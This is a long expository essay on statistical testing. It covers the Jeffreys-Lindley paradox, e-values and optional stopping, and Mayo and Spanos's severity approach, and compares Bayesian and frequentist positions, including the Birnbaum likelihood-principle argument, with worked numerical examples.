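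Datta and colleagues give a lower cutoff for safe tests, √(2·ln(1/α)), which is 2.45 at α = 0.05 and does not change with the sample size. This cutoff is correct if the alternative is a single effect 2.45 standard errors from zero, so the assumed effect must be smaller in a larger trial. With a fixed prior, the cutoff rises with n, as the table shows.

E-values from separate studies can also be multiplied, even if the second study was run because of the first result. The product is still an e-value, but *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"* (Robert, 2024) points out that it does not behave like a product of Bayes factors. Suppose two trials with 100 patients each give z = 3. Each has a BF10 of 8.6, and the product is 73. A Bayesian who analysed all 200 patients together would get 547. The product is smaller because it uses the original wide prior twice, whereas the Bayesian has already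 learned from the first trial roughly how large the effect is.

Grünwald and colleagues suggest that followers of Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys could all accept e-values. But the definition covers both the ordinary 5% test and the Bayes factor that contradicts it in the paradox. The test can be written as an e-value because a statistic that equals 20 when p is below 0.05 and zero otherwise has an expected value of 1 under the null. At n = 10,000 and a z just above 1.96, that e-value is 20, enough to reject the null, while the Bayes factor BF10 is 0.07, which supports the null. To agree, people must therefore choose the same e-value, which again means choosing a prior or a weight function.

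Berger's conditional error probabilities also give an e-value, which equals the inverse of the reported error probability when the test rejects and zero when it accepts. It meets the definition because its expected value under the null is exactly 1 within each stratum. At z = 4 and n = 10,000, the test reports an error probability of 3.2%, so the e-value is 31. *The E-Posterior* (2023) uses this connection to examine what a frequentist may do with the 3.2%. For a frequentist, the 3.2% supports a guarantee about expected losses only for the decision that the test itself makes, whereas a Bayesian may use a posterior probability of 3.2% in any decision.

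### Can optional stopping always produce strong evidence?

Researchers often test their data early and collect more if the result is not yet significant. With ordinary p-values, this raises the error rate. Someone who tests a true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each fifth of the data has a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result, and someone who keeps collecting data and testing forever is certain to get one eventually.

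Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), argues that Bayes factors have the same defect. If the stopping plan is ignored, she writes, a researcher can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null. Wagenmakers and other Bayesians reply that the stopping plan is irrelevant because it changes the probability of the data by the same factor under both hypotheses, and so cancels from the ratio. This shows that the stopping plan does not change the Bayes factor, but not how often a misleading one will occur, which is Mayo's question.

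The answer depends on how the researcher calculates the Bayes factor. In her supporting note, Mayo compares the null with the best-fitting alternative, the observed mean. The ratio is then exp(z²/2), which reaches 20 at z = 2.45. If sampling continues forever, z will eventually exceed 2.45 even if the null is true, so Mayo is right about this ratio. However, the ratio is not an e-value, because its expected value under the null is infinite when the researcher chooses the alternative after seeing the data. Bayarri and colleagues warn that the bound based on −e·p·ln p also fails if the p-value ignores optional stopping.

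Mayo also cites the statistician Peter Armitage's argument that, with a flat prior, the posterior probability of a negative mean equals the one-sided p-value, so optional stopping can push it below 2.5% when the true mean is exactly zero. Bartlett's shrinking prior has a similar weakness. If that prior is always 6.4 standard errors wide, BF10 depends only on z and reaches 20 whenever z reaches 3.2, which is also certain to happen eventually.

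Mayo's claim is false if a proper prior is fixed in advance. The z² required for a Bayes factor of 20 grows roughly as ln n + 6, while the largest values of z² under a true null grow only as 2·ln(ln n). A researcher who doesn't reach the threshold early will therefore probably never reach it. If the null is true, the chance of ever reaching it is at most 5%.

Mayo acknowledges a 1/k bound but restricts it to two exact hypotheses chosen in advance, one of which must be true. This restriction is too narrow, because the proof also covers an alternative with many possible effects, provided its prior is proper and fixed. But Mayo is right that optional stopping makes misleading results more common. When the null is true, someone who tests once, at n = 10,000, has about a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20, while the bound for someone who can stop at any time is one in 20. The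 bound is weak at lower thresholds. It is 10% for a Bayes factor of 10 and 33% for a Bayes factor of 3.

### What the bound does not cover

The proof assumes that the null gives the data a single probability. Suppose instead that the null is μ ≤ 0 and the alternative is μ > 0, and that each has half of the same normal prior. In a large sample, BF10 reaches 20 when z reaches 1.67. If the true mean is exactly zero, the null is true, but a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to see z pass 1.67 eventually and so find strong evidence against the null. The bound still holds on average over the negative means in the null's prior, but it fails at zero.

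Grünwald and colleagues' main theorem addresses this problem by showing that e-values exist for nulls and alternatives with many possible values. The e-values that grow fastest when the alternative is true are Bayes factors with specially chosen priors, including one for the null. In the one-sided example, the null's prior puts all its probability on zero, the value hardest to distinguish from a positive effect. The resulting Bayes factor has an expected value of at most 1 for every mean in the null. But a Bayesian who thinks the drug may well lower blood pressure does not believe this prior, so using it to get the guarantee means giving up the Bayesian interpretation.

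The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the hypothesis before seeing the data. Mayo describes a clinical trial that finds no benefit overall, after which someone searches the data for a group of patients who did better on the treatment. With 100 patients in each group and no real effects, any given group has a 0.11% chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent comparisons does so is about 65%. The largest of many e-values is not an e-value, but their average is. A researcher who tried 1,000 comparisons can therefore divide the largest Bayes factor by 1,000 and keep the guarantee. This works only if the researcher reports every comparison, and readers cannot tell from the selected group's Bayes factor how many there were.

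Finally, the bound limits false evidence against the null but not false evidence for it. If the hypotheses are exchanged, a similar bound holds only on average over the prior: when the alternative is true, BF01 reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. For a particular small effect, it can happen far more often. If the true mean is 0.01σ, 78% of samples with n = 10,000 favour the null by at least 20 to one. Mayo, like Bernardo, attributes this lack of control over type II errors to the lump of prior probability placed on zero.

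## What do error statisticians think the paradox shows?

Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos defend the significance test. They call their approach error statistics because it judges evidence by how reliably a method would have exposed a mistake. In their view, a p-value of 0.05 from a very large sample is sound evidence that the mean differs from zero, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence of a large difference. Tests on large samples can detect tiny effects, so a result that is only just significant indicates a tiny effect. Mayo and Spanos would report how large an effect the data warrant, and they would not reject the test's result because of a prior.

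Spanos set out this reading in *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?* (2013). What he calls the "fallacy of rejection" is treating a rejected null as equally good evidence for a particular alternative whatever the sample size. The "fallacy of acceptance" is treating a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it, and he thinks Bayesian testing involves this mistake. Psychologists made the first mistake in a 1963 study by Rosenthal and Gaito. They had more confidence in a result with a given p-value when it came from a larger sample, even though the same p-value then indicates a smaller effect.

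### Which effects do the data warrant?

In Mayo and Spanos's account, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. The severity is the probability of that worse fit.

Take the claim that the true mean exceeds some value μ₁, made after a test has rejected zero because the sample mean was too high. A worse fit would be a smaller sample mean. The claim is false if the true mean is μ₁ or anything lower, and a smaller sample mean is least probable when the true mean is exactly μ₁. Calculating the probability at that value gives

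severity of (μ > μ₁) = Φ(z − √n·μ₁/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Let σ = 1 and z = 1.96. With 100 observations, the sample mean is 0.196. The claim that the true mean exceeds 0.1 has a severity of Φ(0.96), or 0.83, because 83% of samples would have a smaller mean than this one if the true mean were 0.1. With 10,000 observations, the sample mean is 0.0196, and a severity of 0.83 supports only the claim that the true mean exceeds 0.01. The claim that it exceeds 0.03 has a severity of 0.15, because 85% of samples would have a larger mean than this one if the true mean were 0.03.

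| Claim | Severity, n = 100 | Severity, n = 1,000 | Severity, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ > 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| μ > 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| μ > 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| μ > 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | practically 0 |

Mayo asks researchers to report at least one claim that the data do not warrant. Her benchmark is the claim that the true mean exceeds the observed mean, which always has a severity of 0.5.

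The severity of the opposite claim, that the mean is at most μ₁, is one minus the number in the table. At n = 10,000, the claim that the mean is at most 0.04 has a severity of 0.98. An error statistician therefore reports a positive effect of no more than about 0.04, whereas a Bayesian with τ = σ finds the data almost 15 times as probable under a mean of exactly zero as under the alternative. The two would probably still agree on whether the drug is worth prescribing.

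These numbers contain the same information as a full set of confidence intervals, because the severity of μ > μ₁ is the confidence level of the one-sided interval that starts at μ₁. *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* (Sprenger, 2013) notes that an ordinary confidence interval keeps readers from mistaking a tiny effect for a large one. Mayo replies that severity also distinguishes between the values inside an interval. For example, the one-sided 97.5% interval runs from zero upwards at all three sample sizes, but the severities in the lower rows of the table differ sharply between sample sizes.

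### A theory that predicts exactly one-fifth

Spanos's main example comes from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one-fifth of certain particle collisions will be of type A. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 (20.165%) are of type A. This is 3.0 standard errors above the prediction, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0027. But if the alternative hypothesis treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally probable, the Bayes factor is 8.1 in favour of exactly one-fifth.

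Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, calculates the severity of several claims from the same data.

| Claim about the true proportion | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 0.2000 | 0.999 |
| Above 0.2008 | 0.939 |
| Above 0.2010 | 0.882 |
| Above 0.2015 | 0.609 |
| Above 0.2020 | 0.264 |
| Above 0.2030 | 0.007 |

If a claim needs a severity of 0.9, the largest excess over the prediction that the data warrant is 0.00095. Spanos leaves it to physicists to decide whether an excess of that size matters.

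This answer works well when only large effects matter. But a theory that predicts exactly one-fifth is false even if the true proportion is 0.2009. The two methods still conflict over whether there is any excess at all, with a severity of 0.999 for some excess and a Bayes factor of 8.1 in favor of none. The severity report agrees with the p-value and adds information about the size of the effect.

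Spanos argues that the Bayes factor is unreliable here because it favours other values even more than the null value of 0.2. With the observed proportion as the null instead, the Bayes factor is 722, which is 89 times as high. Every value between 0.2 and 0.2033 also has a higher Bayes factor than 0.2. In an article written in response to Spanos, Robert says that nobody was interested in those values before the data suggested them. The best-fitting value almost never equals the true one, so even a true null would have neighbours that fit better.

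Robert's reply is convincing on this point, but the Bayes factor of 8.1 still depends heavily on the prior. As with the psychokinesis data, a narrower uniform prior would lower it. If the prior covered only proportions from about 0.138 to 0.262, the Bayes factor would be 1.

Spanos also claims that the Bayes factor takes no account of sample size, but Robert is right that it depends on n. Spanos scales the data down to 11 type A collisions out of 53 and gets a similar Bayes factor, about 7.2. This keeps the proportion of type A collisions roughly constant, but z falls from 3.0 to 0.14. To keep z near 3 with 53 collisions, about 19 must be of type A, and the Bayes factor is then nearly six to one against the theory.

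Spanos also argues that Lindley implicitly assumes in his limit that the null is true, because if z stays fixed as the sample grows, the sample mean must converge to the null value. But a true null would produce this convergence, and a test should favour the null when it occurs.

Robert's criticism of severity itself is stronger. Users have to choose a severity threshold, such as 0.9, and then decide whether the resulting discrepancy is large enough to matter. The second decision implies a view about how serious errors are, which Spanos does not state. Robert also thinks Spanos does not define evidence or explain what the test is for. He is suspicious of the significance level in the example, which Spanos sets at 0.003 because the sample is large, since the p-value is just below it at 0.0027. An error statistician can answer that the table lets readers apply their own thresholds, but anyone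 who wants a verdict still has to choose a threshold and decide whether the discrepancy matters.

Robert also objects that Spanos starts with a two-sided test and switches to a one-sided claim after seeing the direction of the observed effect. Mayo treats a two-sided test as two one-sided tests and doubles the p-value to allow for this choice, but the severity of 0.999 includes no such correction. If the null is exactly true, a claim in the direction of the observed effect reaches a severity of 0.975 in 5% of samples, not 2.5%.

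### The charge against the point mass

Mayo puts more of the blame on the Bayesian test, which places a lump of prior probability on zero. She quotes Casella and Berger's complaint that this amounts to "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible". Jeffreys meant such a prior for scientific laws, and Mayo objects to using it in routine replacements for significance tests, where the null is often only a reference point. She notes that even the Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage thought tests of an exact null were seldom appropriate unless the null deserved special credence at the outset.

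Sprenger, a critic of severity, agrees with part of this. He thinks assigning a positive probability to an exact value is misleading, because that value is hardly more credible than the values right next to it.

However, the size of the lump of prior probability on the null matters less than the wide spread of the prior under the alternative. If the null has a prior probability of 10% instead of 50%, its posterior probability at n = 10,000 and z = 1.96 is still 62%.

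An example by the statistician Stephen Senn shows how much the choice of prior can matter. Two scientists test a drug and agree on how likely it is to help and by how much. The first thinks that a drug that does not help may do harm, while the second thinks it will do nothing. The trial gives z = 1.65. The first scientist now puts the probability that the drug does not help at 1 in 20, and the second puts it at 19 in 20. A normal prior has to be about 140 standard errors wide to produce such an extreme contrast, so most real disagreements would be milder. But Senn is still right that if two Bayesians can differ this much, a difference between a p-value and one of their posteriors does not by itself discredit the p-value.

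Mayo's more specific complaint is that type II errors are uncontrolled. The table gives each test's chance of missing a real effect in the running example with n = 10,000.

| True mean | 5% test does not reject zero | Bayes factor favours zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 48% | 85% |
| 0.03 | 15% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Both tests usually miss an effect of 0.01, as any test with a low false-alarm rate would at this sample size. But a significance tester who does not reject zero can say that the data leave the question open, whereas in the Bayesian test the same data count as support for zero. If the true mean were 0.03, about half of all samples would give this misleading support.

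A Bayesian can reply that these errors are rare on average. If real effects follow the prior, the Bayes factor favours a false null in only 2.4% of samples. Mayo would not accept an average over a prior as error control, because she wants to know how the test performs at each possible effect size. Her figures on type II error apply equally to a frequentist who minimises α + β with the same prior as a weight function, since that frequentist keeps the null in the same samples. But the frequentist can describe this as a decision, without claiming that the data support an effect of zero.

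### Does severity ignore the hypothesis under test?

van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, criticise severity with an example of Mayo's. A water plant discharges cooling water that should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency for the ecosystem. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. The test rejects 150, and the claim that the true mean exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84. The claim that it exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16, so the data do not warrant it.

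If the normal temperature were 100 degrees, the severity of "above 153" would still be 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues take this to show that severity ignores the competing hypothesis. They think that water at 152 degrees would obviously call for action in that case, and that evidence for one hypothesis is always relative to another.

Mayo answers that the null remains part of the report, because the test statistic measures the distance from it. With a null of 100, an observed mean of 152 would be more than 50 standard errors too high, and she would suspect a faulty instrument. She also rejects the comparison between 153 and 100. The observed mean is far more probable if the true mean is 153 than if it is 100, but the same argument would support 154. Both comparisons leave out the values in between, some of which fit better.

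The critics are right that the formula contains the observed mean and the claimed value but not the null. Mayo is right that changing the null gives no new reason to believe that the water is above 153 degrees. If 100 degrees were normal, water at 152 would need urgent attention because it is already so hot, not because the data show that it has passed 153.

The same feature of severity matters more for the paradox, because a physicist may have a strong theoretical argument that the mean is exactly zero and cannot include it in the calculation. At n = 10,000, the claim that the mean exceeds 0.01 has a severity of 0.83 with or without that argument. Sprenger objects that researchers can therefore use error statistics to answer only directional questions, about which departures from the null the data warrant. They cannot use it to judge whether the null is a good enough substitute for a more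 general model, which is a common reason for running a two-sided test.

Mayo accepts the restriction and thinks science usually works this way. Her example is the bending of starlight by the sun. Researchers could treat the eclipse data as a one-sided test of whether the deflection was larger than the 0.87 arcseconds that Newton's theory allowed. They then had to rule out other explanations of the effect, one at a time. A precise estimate came only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars. At each stage the data supported particular claims about the deflection, and nobody needed a probability for Einstein's whole theory. This is a reasonable description of how evidence accumulated, but it means that researchers can never use severity to favour exactly Einstein's value over all its neighbours.

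### The same number from a flat prior

A Bayesian can calculate severity in the running example without mentioning tests at all. Under the flat prior that reproduces one-sided p-values, the posterior probability that μ exceeds μ₁ is

Φ((x̄ − μ₁)/(σ/√n)) = Φ(z − √n·μ₁/σ)

which is the formula for severity. Every number in the first table of this section is also a posterior probability under a flat prior.

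Robert considers this the most natural way to read severity, though he doubts that Mayo and Spanos would approve. On this reading, the severity threshold marks a point on a Bayesian's probability distribution. Sprenger argues that because severity is closely linked to one-sided p-values, it shares their faults and is a poor guide to how credible a claim is. He adds that Casella and Berger's match between p-values and posterior probabilities depends on substantial assumptions about the model.

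The choice of prior can make a large difference here. At n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, the claim that the mean is positive has a severity of 0.975, but a Bayesian who puts half the prior probability on zero gives the claim a probability of only 6%.

Mayo acknowledges that error probabilities and posteriors are equal in special cases, but denies that they mean the same thing. Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and a badly tested claim may still be probable for other reasons. Severity and the flat-prior posterior also differ when researchers stop early or search for a favourable result, because doing so lowers the severity but leaves the posterior unchanged.

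A result one standard error above zero shows the difference in interpretation. The claim of a positive effect has a severity of 0.84, and a Bayesian with a flat prior would give odds of about five to one that the effect is positive. Gelman finds such odds absurd for a result that chance could easily produce, and he would use a prior that favours small effects. Mayo sees no need for a prior. She considers the claim poorly tested because 16% of samples would give a larger value if there were no effect.

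Yet in the cooling-water example she treats the same 0.84 as a fairly good indication that the temperature exceeds 151 degrees. In that case the test had already rejected 150, whereas a result one standard error from zero does not reject the null hypothesis. Even so, readers cannot judge the strength of the evidence from the number alone, which supports Robert's complaint about the threshold.

### Why error statisticians need not minimise the weighted sum

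Mayo does not object to lowering α as the sample grows, which is consistent with both Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's. But error statisticians have less reason to do so than other frequentists, because their conclusion does not depend on whether a result falls just inside or just outside the cutoff. The severity of each claim depends on z and n and already accounts for the sample's sensitivity.

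Spanos also doubts that anyone can find a good general rule for α. Power depends on more than the sample size, so he expects only "crude rules of thumb". A stricter α also produces more non-significant results, which researchers may misread as support for the null (the fallacy of acceptance).

The weighted error sum raises a further difficulty for error statisticians because its weight function plays the same role as a Bayesian's prior. Mayo treats the true mean as a fixed number and does not assign it a probability distribution. She also considers a low long-run error rate necessary but not sufficient for good evidence, because it describes the procedure as a whole, and researchers want to know how well the procedure tested a particular claim.

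However, using a fixed threshold for severity still causes a problem. Glymour shows in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that if the true mean is exactly μ₁, the severity of the claim μ > μ₁ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the sample size. A researcher who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.9 will therefore accept this false one in 10% of samples. Glymour concludes that the threshold has to approach 1 as the sample grows, much as α has to approach zero.

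The difficulty arises only when the true mean equals μ₁. If the true mean is below μ₁, the severity of the false claim that it exceeds μ₁ goes to zero as data accumulate. But in the paradox, μ₁ is the null value. If a drug has no effect, the claim of a positive effect will reach a severity of 0.975 in 2.5% of trials, whatever their size. A severity report shows readers that the supposed effect is tiny, but it does not make the false claim less frequent.

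### A severity report for Bayes factors

Mayo proposes adding to Bayes factor tests a report, even a qualitative one, of how severely the claims of interest have passed, rather than setting a new α. She suggests that Wagenmakers, who develops Bayes factor software for psychologists, might add one. She cites a precedent in drug regulation, where agencies use simulations to estimate the type I error rate of some Bayesian trials.

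Her definition does not specify how to measure the fit between data and claim, so one can use the Bayes factor. Robert similarly remarks that one could calculate severity thresholds for a Bayes factor as for any other statistic. At n = 10,000 and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor favours zero by 14.7 to one. If the true mean were 0.03, 85% of samples would have given zero less support than this. If it were 0.01, only 17% would have. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against effects of 0.03 or more, but it hardly tests zero against an effect of 0.01. The Bayes factor alone does not show this difference.

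Van Dongen and colleagues prefer to build severity into an experiment's design. They recommend choosing hypotheses that make specific and clearly different predictions, and collecting enough observations to make misleading evidence improbable. In one example, two groups of 36 people are too few to test zero against an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If that effect is real, the Bayes factor misleadingly supports zero 9.6% of the time and is inconclusive 55% of the time. With 190 people per group, these figures drop to 0.2% and 1%. If the real effect were smaller than 0.4, misleading support for zero would be more common.

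Mayo welcomes the planning but finds it insufficient, because van Dongen and colleagues accept that a given Bayes factor means the same after a severe test as after a lax one. Her report would have to change with the stopping plan, whereas their software's results need not. In the running example, her report would also give both a Bayes factor of 14.7 in favour of zero and a severity of 0.975 for a positive effect. Readers who wanted to know whether the effect was exactly zero would still have to decide which number to trust.

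## What do the two schools still dispute when their tests agree?

Suppose a frequentist and a Bayesian agree on the cutoff for the drug trial. With n = 10,000, τ = σ and equal weights, both reject the null when |z| > 3.035, so they make the same decision on every possible sample. They can still disagree about where the weights came from, whether the test's error rates affect the meaning of a particular result, and what it means to reject a hypothesis.

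### Are the weights priors in disguise?

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the test. Minimising 4α + β and minimising 40α + 10β both lead to the rule that rejects when BF10 is above 4. A Bayesian who wants the lowest expected loss also rejects when BF10 passes a cutoff, which is

a/b = prior odds on the null × (loss from a false rejection/loss from a missed effect)

A ratio of 4 therefore fits many combinations of belief and cost.

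| Prior probability of the null | Loss from a false rejection, relative to a missed effect | Probability of the null after a result with BF10 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 6% |
| 50% | 4 | 20% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 97.6% | 0.1 | 91% |

People who hold these four views reject the null in the same samples. Yet after a borderline result, one thinks the null is very probably false and another thinks it is very probably true. Their decisions don't show who believes which, or whether any of them is a frequentist.

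Statisticians who recommend the weighted sum disagree about what the weights should be. Grieve reviews proposals that use the losses from the errors, the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, or the product of the two. Using losses alone gives the same test as using the product with even prior odds.

Bayesians argue that the weights must be priors and losses because nothing else could justify them. Someone who sets a/b at 4 instead of ¼ needs a reason, and the obvious ones are that the null is probably true or that wrongly rejecting it would do a lot of harm. Leonard Savage concluded that anyone who chooses consistently between error rates is "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

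Birnbaum accepted that such a person behaves like a Bayesian but denied that this makes them one. Savage's conclusion follows only if acting as if one holds a belief is the same as holding it. A frequentist may have no opinion about how probable the null is, or may not trust any available estimate of the losses, but still have to choose a test.

### What Wald's theorem requires

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, seems to support Savage. A test is admissible if no other test does better on one type of error without doing worse on the other. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible test is the best test for some combination of prior and losses, or a limit of such tests.

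When both hypotheses are exact, a diagram shows why. Each test is a point, with α on one axis and β on the other. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between two tests can produce any point on the line between them, so the available points form a convex region. The admissible tests lie along its lower left edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it that touches the region without crossing it, and the line's slope gives the ratio a/b for which that test minimises aα + bβ.

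Even the ordinary 5% test has such a ratio. If the mean is either zero or 0.2σ, the one-sided 5% test is the best choice for a ratio of 3.6 at n = 100 and 0.24 at n = 400. Both tests are admissible, and the theorem covers only one experiment at a time, so it gives no reason to rule out either. The objection to a fixed α comes from Lindley and Savage's further requirement that the ratio stay the same across experiments.

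Under the theorem, a frequentist also need not believe the prior that matches a test. In Grieve's restless legs trial, where a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, a cautious planner might want to minimize the expected loss under whichever hypothesis makes it larger. That means setting 3α equal to β, as in Maier and Lakens's balancing rule, and it requires no prior. The resulting test is also the best one for a Bayesian who gives the null a probability of 43%. With ten times as many patients, the matching probability would be 49%. This change doesn't reflect a new belief about the drug, because both probabilities come only from the planner's wish to guard against the worst case.

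A Bayesian can answer that the planner's policy is inconsistent across trials of different sizes, which it is by Lindley and Savage's standard. A frequentist who keeps a/b constant avoids this objection, but finds it harder to explain what the ratio represents if not a judgement about probabilities and losses.

### Costs alone do not say which effects count

In the drug trial, the frequentist also needs the weight function w(μ) to average β over the possible effects. A Bayesian reads w(μ) as the prior density at μ multiplied by the loss from missing an effect of that size, scaled to total 1, so knowing the losses is not enough to work out w(μ).

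Even if missing any effect between 0.01σ and σ, in either direction, is as bad as a false rejection, a tester still has to decide how much weight to give effects between 0.01σ and 0.1σ compared with those between 0.1σ and σ. Spreading the weight evenly over the effects puts 91% of it on the larger ones, while spreading it evenly over their logarithms puts half on each range. At n = 10,000, the first choice gives a cutoff of 2.96 and the second a cutoff of about 2.09, so a result at z = 2.5 rejects the null only under the second. The obvious way to choose between them is to ask how probable it is that a drug has an effect of each size.

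Frequentists have two good replies. One is that w can come from records. If a company has tested hundreds of similar drugs, the distribution of their effects is a frequency, so frequentists can use it. The other is to treat w as a statement of which effects the trial ought to detect. That is legitimate, but unless real effects are distributed like w, the test's average β does not measure how often it will miss them.

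Neyman and Pearson considered priors relevant. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) quotes Pearson's recollection that inferences must use prior information and decisions must take account of utilities, but the pair did without both because it was "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values to these entities". Someone who minimises the weighted sum has to supply values for at least the products of priors and utilities. On this first question, the Bayesians therefore have the better case where the effects vary and nobody has records of them, but a weaker one where the alternative is a single planned effect.

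### Do error rates matter once the data are in?

In the example of the coin that gave nine heads and three tails, one laboratory planned 12 tosses and the other planned to stop at the third tail. If both minimise α + β with the same weight function as before, both get a Bayes factor of 2.7 and reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But the first laboratory's rule rejects a fair coin 19% of the time, and the second's 14%. A frequentist may therefore consider the second laboratory's evidence a little stronger, whereas most Bayesians think the difference in error rates doesn't affect the strength of the evidence.

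The Bayesian answer follows from the likelihood principle. A likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown parameter. If the likelihood functions of two results are proportional, then according to the principle the results are equally good evidence about that parameter. With θ as the probability of heads, the two functions here are

12 tosses: 220·θ⁹(1 − θ)³

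third tail: 55·θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The constants 220 and 55 cancel whenever one compares two values of θ, so the laboratories have the same evidence.

Lindley adds in *The distinction between inference and decision* that error rates depend on results nobody observed, and that it is often unclear which of these to include. For example, an experimenter who stopped after 12 trials might have had time for a thirteenth. Lindley concludes that critics who dislike priors because they bring in something besides the data should object to error rates for the same reason.

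Frequentists answer with optional stopping. In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) describes a researcher who tests after every observation and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, at observation 169. The likelihood function is the same as if the researcher had planned 169 observations, but when the null is true, testing after every observation gives about a 40% chance of finding a significant result by then.

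### Birnbaum's argument and Mayo's objection

In 1962 Birnbaum argued that frequentists are committed to the likelihood principle because it follows from two ideas that many of them accept. The coin example illustrates his argument.

1. Imagine that a laboratory draws lots to choose between the two plans, and then gets nine heads and three tails.
2. Given that result, the probability that the laboratory used the 12-toss plan is 220/275, or 80%, whatever the value of θ. Knowing which plan it used therefore gives no information about θ. By the sufficiency principle, results that differ only in such an uninformative detail are equivalent, so it does not matter which plan produced the nine heads and three tails.
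3. By the conditionality principle, the lottery itself is irrelevant once the laboratory knows which plan it used. The result means the same as it would have meant if there had been no lottery.
4. The result from the 12-toss plan is therefore equivalent to the result from the other plan, even in laboratories that never drew lots.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihood functions. This is awkward for frequentists because few want to deny the third step, Cox's point that a laboratory should judge a measurement by the instrument it actually used.

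Mayo objects that a frequentist cannot carry out the second and third steps together. In the combined experiment, the one-sided p-value for nine heads and three tails is 0.053, the average of the p-values for the two plans. In the second step, the results count as equivalent because both get this average. But in the third step, the frequentist must discard the average and use the p-value for the plan that was carried out, 0.073 or 0.033. A frequentist who always follows the third step never uses 0.053, and so has no reason to call the results equivalent.

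Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, replies that Mayo has attacked a different premise. Birnbaum's conditionality principle is a claim that two pieces of evidence are equivalent, but Mayo turned it into an instruction about which calculation to perform. If the equivalences in both steps hold, the conclusion follows. Evans (2014), in a comment with the same title, accepts Mayo's explanation of why using the two principles together conflicts with frequentism, but does not think it fully refutes Birnbaum's theorem.

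Dawid is right about the theorem as Birnbaum stated it, but Mayo's article describes a consistent position for frequentists. They can first settle which experiment took place, then apply the sufficiency principle only within that experiment. This requires them to reject Birnbaum's second step, which applies sufficiency across the lottery. That is a real concession, but a small one for people who never accepted that evidence is independent of the sampling plan.

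The dispute depends less on Birnbaum's theorem than its fame suggests. Evans notes that for Bayesians with proper priors, a form of the likelihood principle follows from the rules of conditional probability, so they do not need Birnbaum's proof. Birnbaum later gave up the principle because it offered no control over the probability of being misled. Mayo points out that some objective Bayesians violate it because they choose their priors partly based on the sampling plan.

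### Can a Bayesian demand low error rates and keep the principle?

Van Dongen and colleagues try to give severity a place in Bayesian testing. As Mayo quotes them, there is evidence for a claim if and only if two conditions hold:

- the Bayes factor in its favour passes a threshold suited to the context;
- the probability of finding misleading evidence for the claim, if its competitor is true, is low.

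They also accept that the evidence in a given set of data stays the same however severe the test was. Mayo argues that these statements contradict each other. The second condition refers to results that could have occurred but didn't, and under the likelihood principle such results cannot affect the evidence once the data have been observed.

She is right about the wording, because if both conditions are necessary for evidence, one laboratory could have evidence while another with an identical likelihood function has none. The simplest fix is to drop the "only if" and treat the second condition as advice about planning. The statistician Richard Royall took this view, holding that the probability of misleading evidence matters when designing a study but not when interpreting its results. Most of what van Dongen and colleagues recommend fits this reading.

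For planning, they measure the expected strength of the evidence by the average absolute value of the logarithm of the Bayes factor. In their example, 20 patients receive each of two treatments, with success rates of 25% and 75%. A vague hypothesis puts the first rate below 50% and the second above 50%, while a specific one puts the first between 20% and 30% and the second between 70% and 80%. Compared with a model that allows any rates, the data favour the vague hypothesis by 3.9 to one and the specific one by 16.5 to one. The expected strength of the evidence, calculated before seeing the data, is also about twice as high for the specific hypothesis.

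Mayo replies that the Bayes factor between two specific hypotheses can be high even when both are badly tested. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second, so the Bayes factor in favour of the first is infinite, but the sighting does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% are white. Her objection does not apply to the drug trial, because the null and the alternative together cover every possible mean. The dispute over the trial depends on whether the way researchers arrived at a hypothesis changes the evidence for it.

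### A hypothesis found by searching the data

Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone, and a researcher examines 100 separate groups of 100 patients each. In one group z is 3, and with τ = σ the Bayes factor for an effect in that group is 8.6. A group named in advance would give a z of at least 3 in either direction only 0.27% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 100 groups does so is 24%. Mayo denies that the Bayes factor of 8.6 is good evidence of an effect, because searching this many groups often turns up a large z even when the drug does nothing.

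A common Bayesian reply is that an effect in one odd group was improbable to begin with, so it stays improbable even after a Bayes factor of 8.6. Mayo answers that this "misidentifies what the problem really is". She says the problem is that the search made the test worse at exposing a mistake, not that it made the hypothesis less believable. She adds that lowering the prior because of how someone ran the experiment would be incoherent by Bayesian standards. This objection works only against a Bayesian who lowers the prior after learning of the search, not against one who thought the effect improbable all along.

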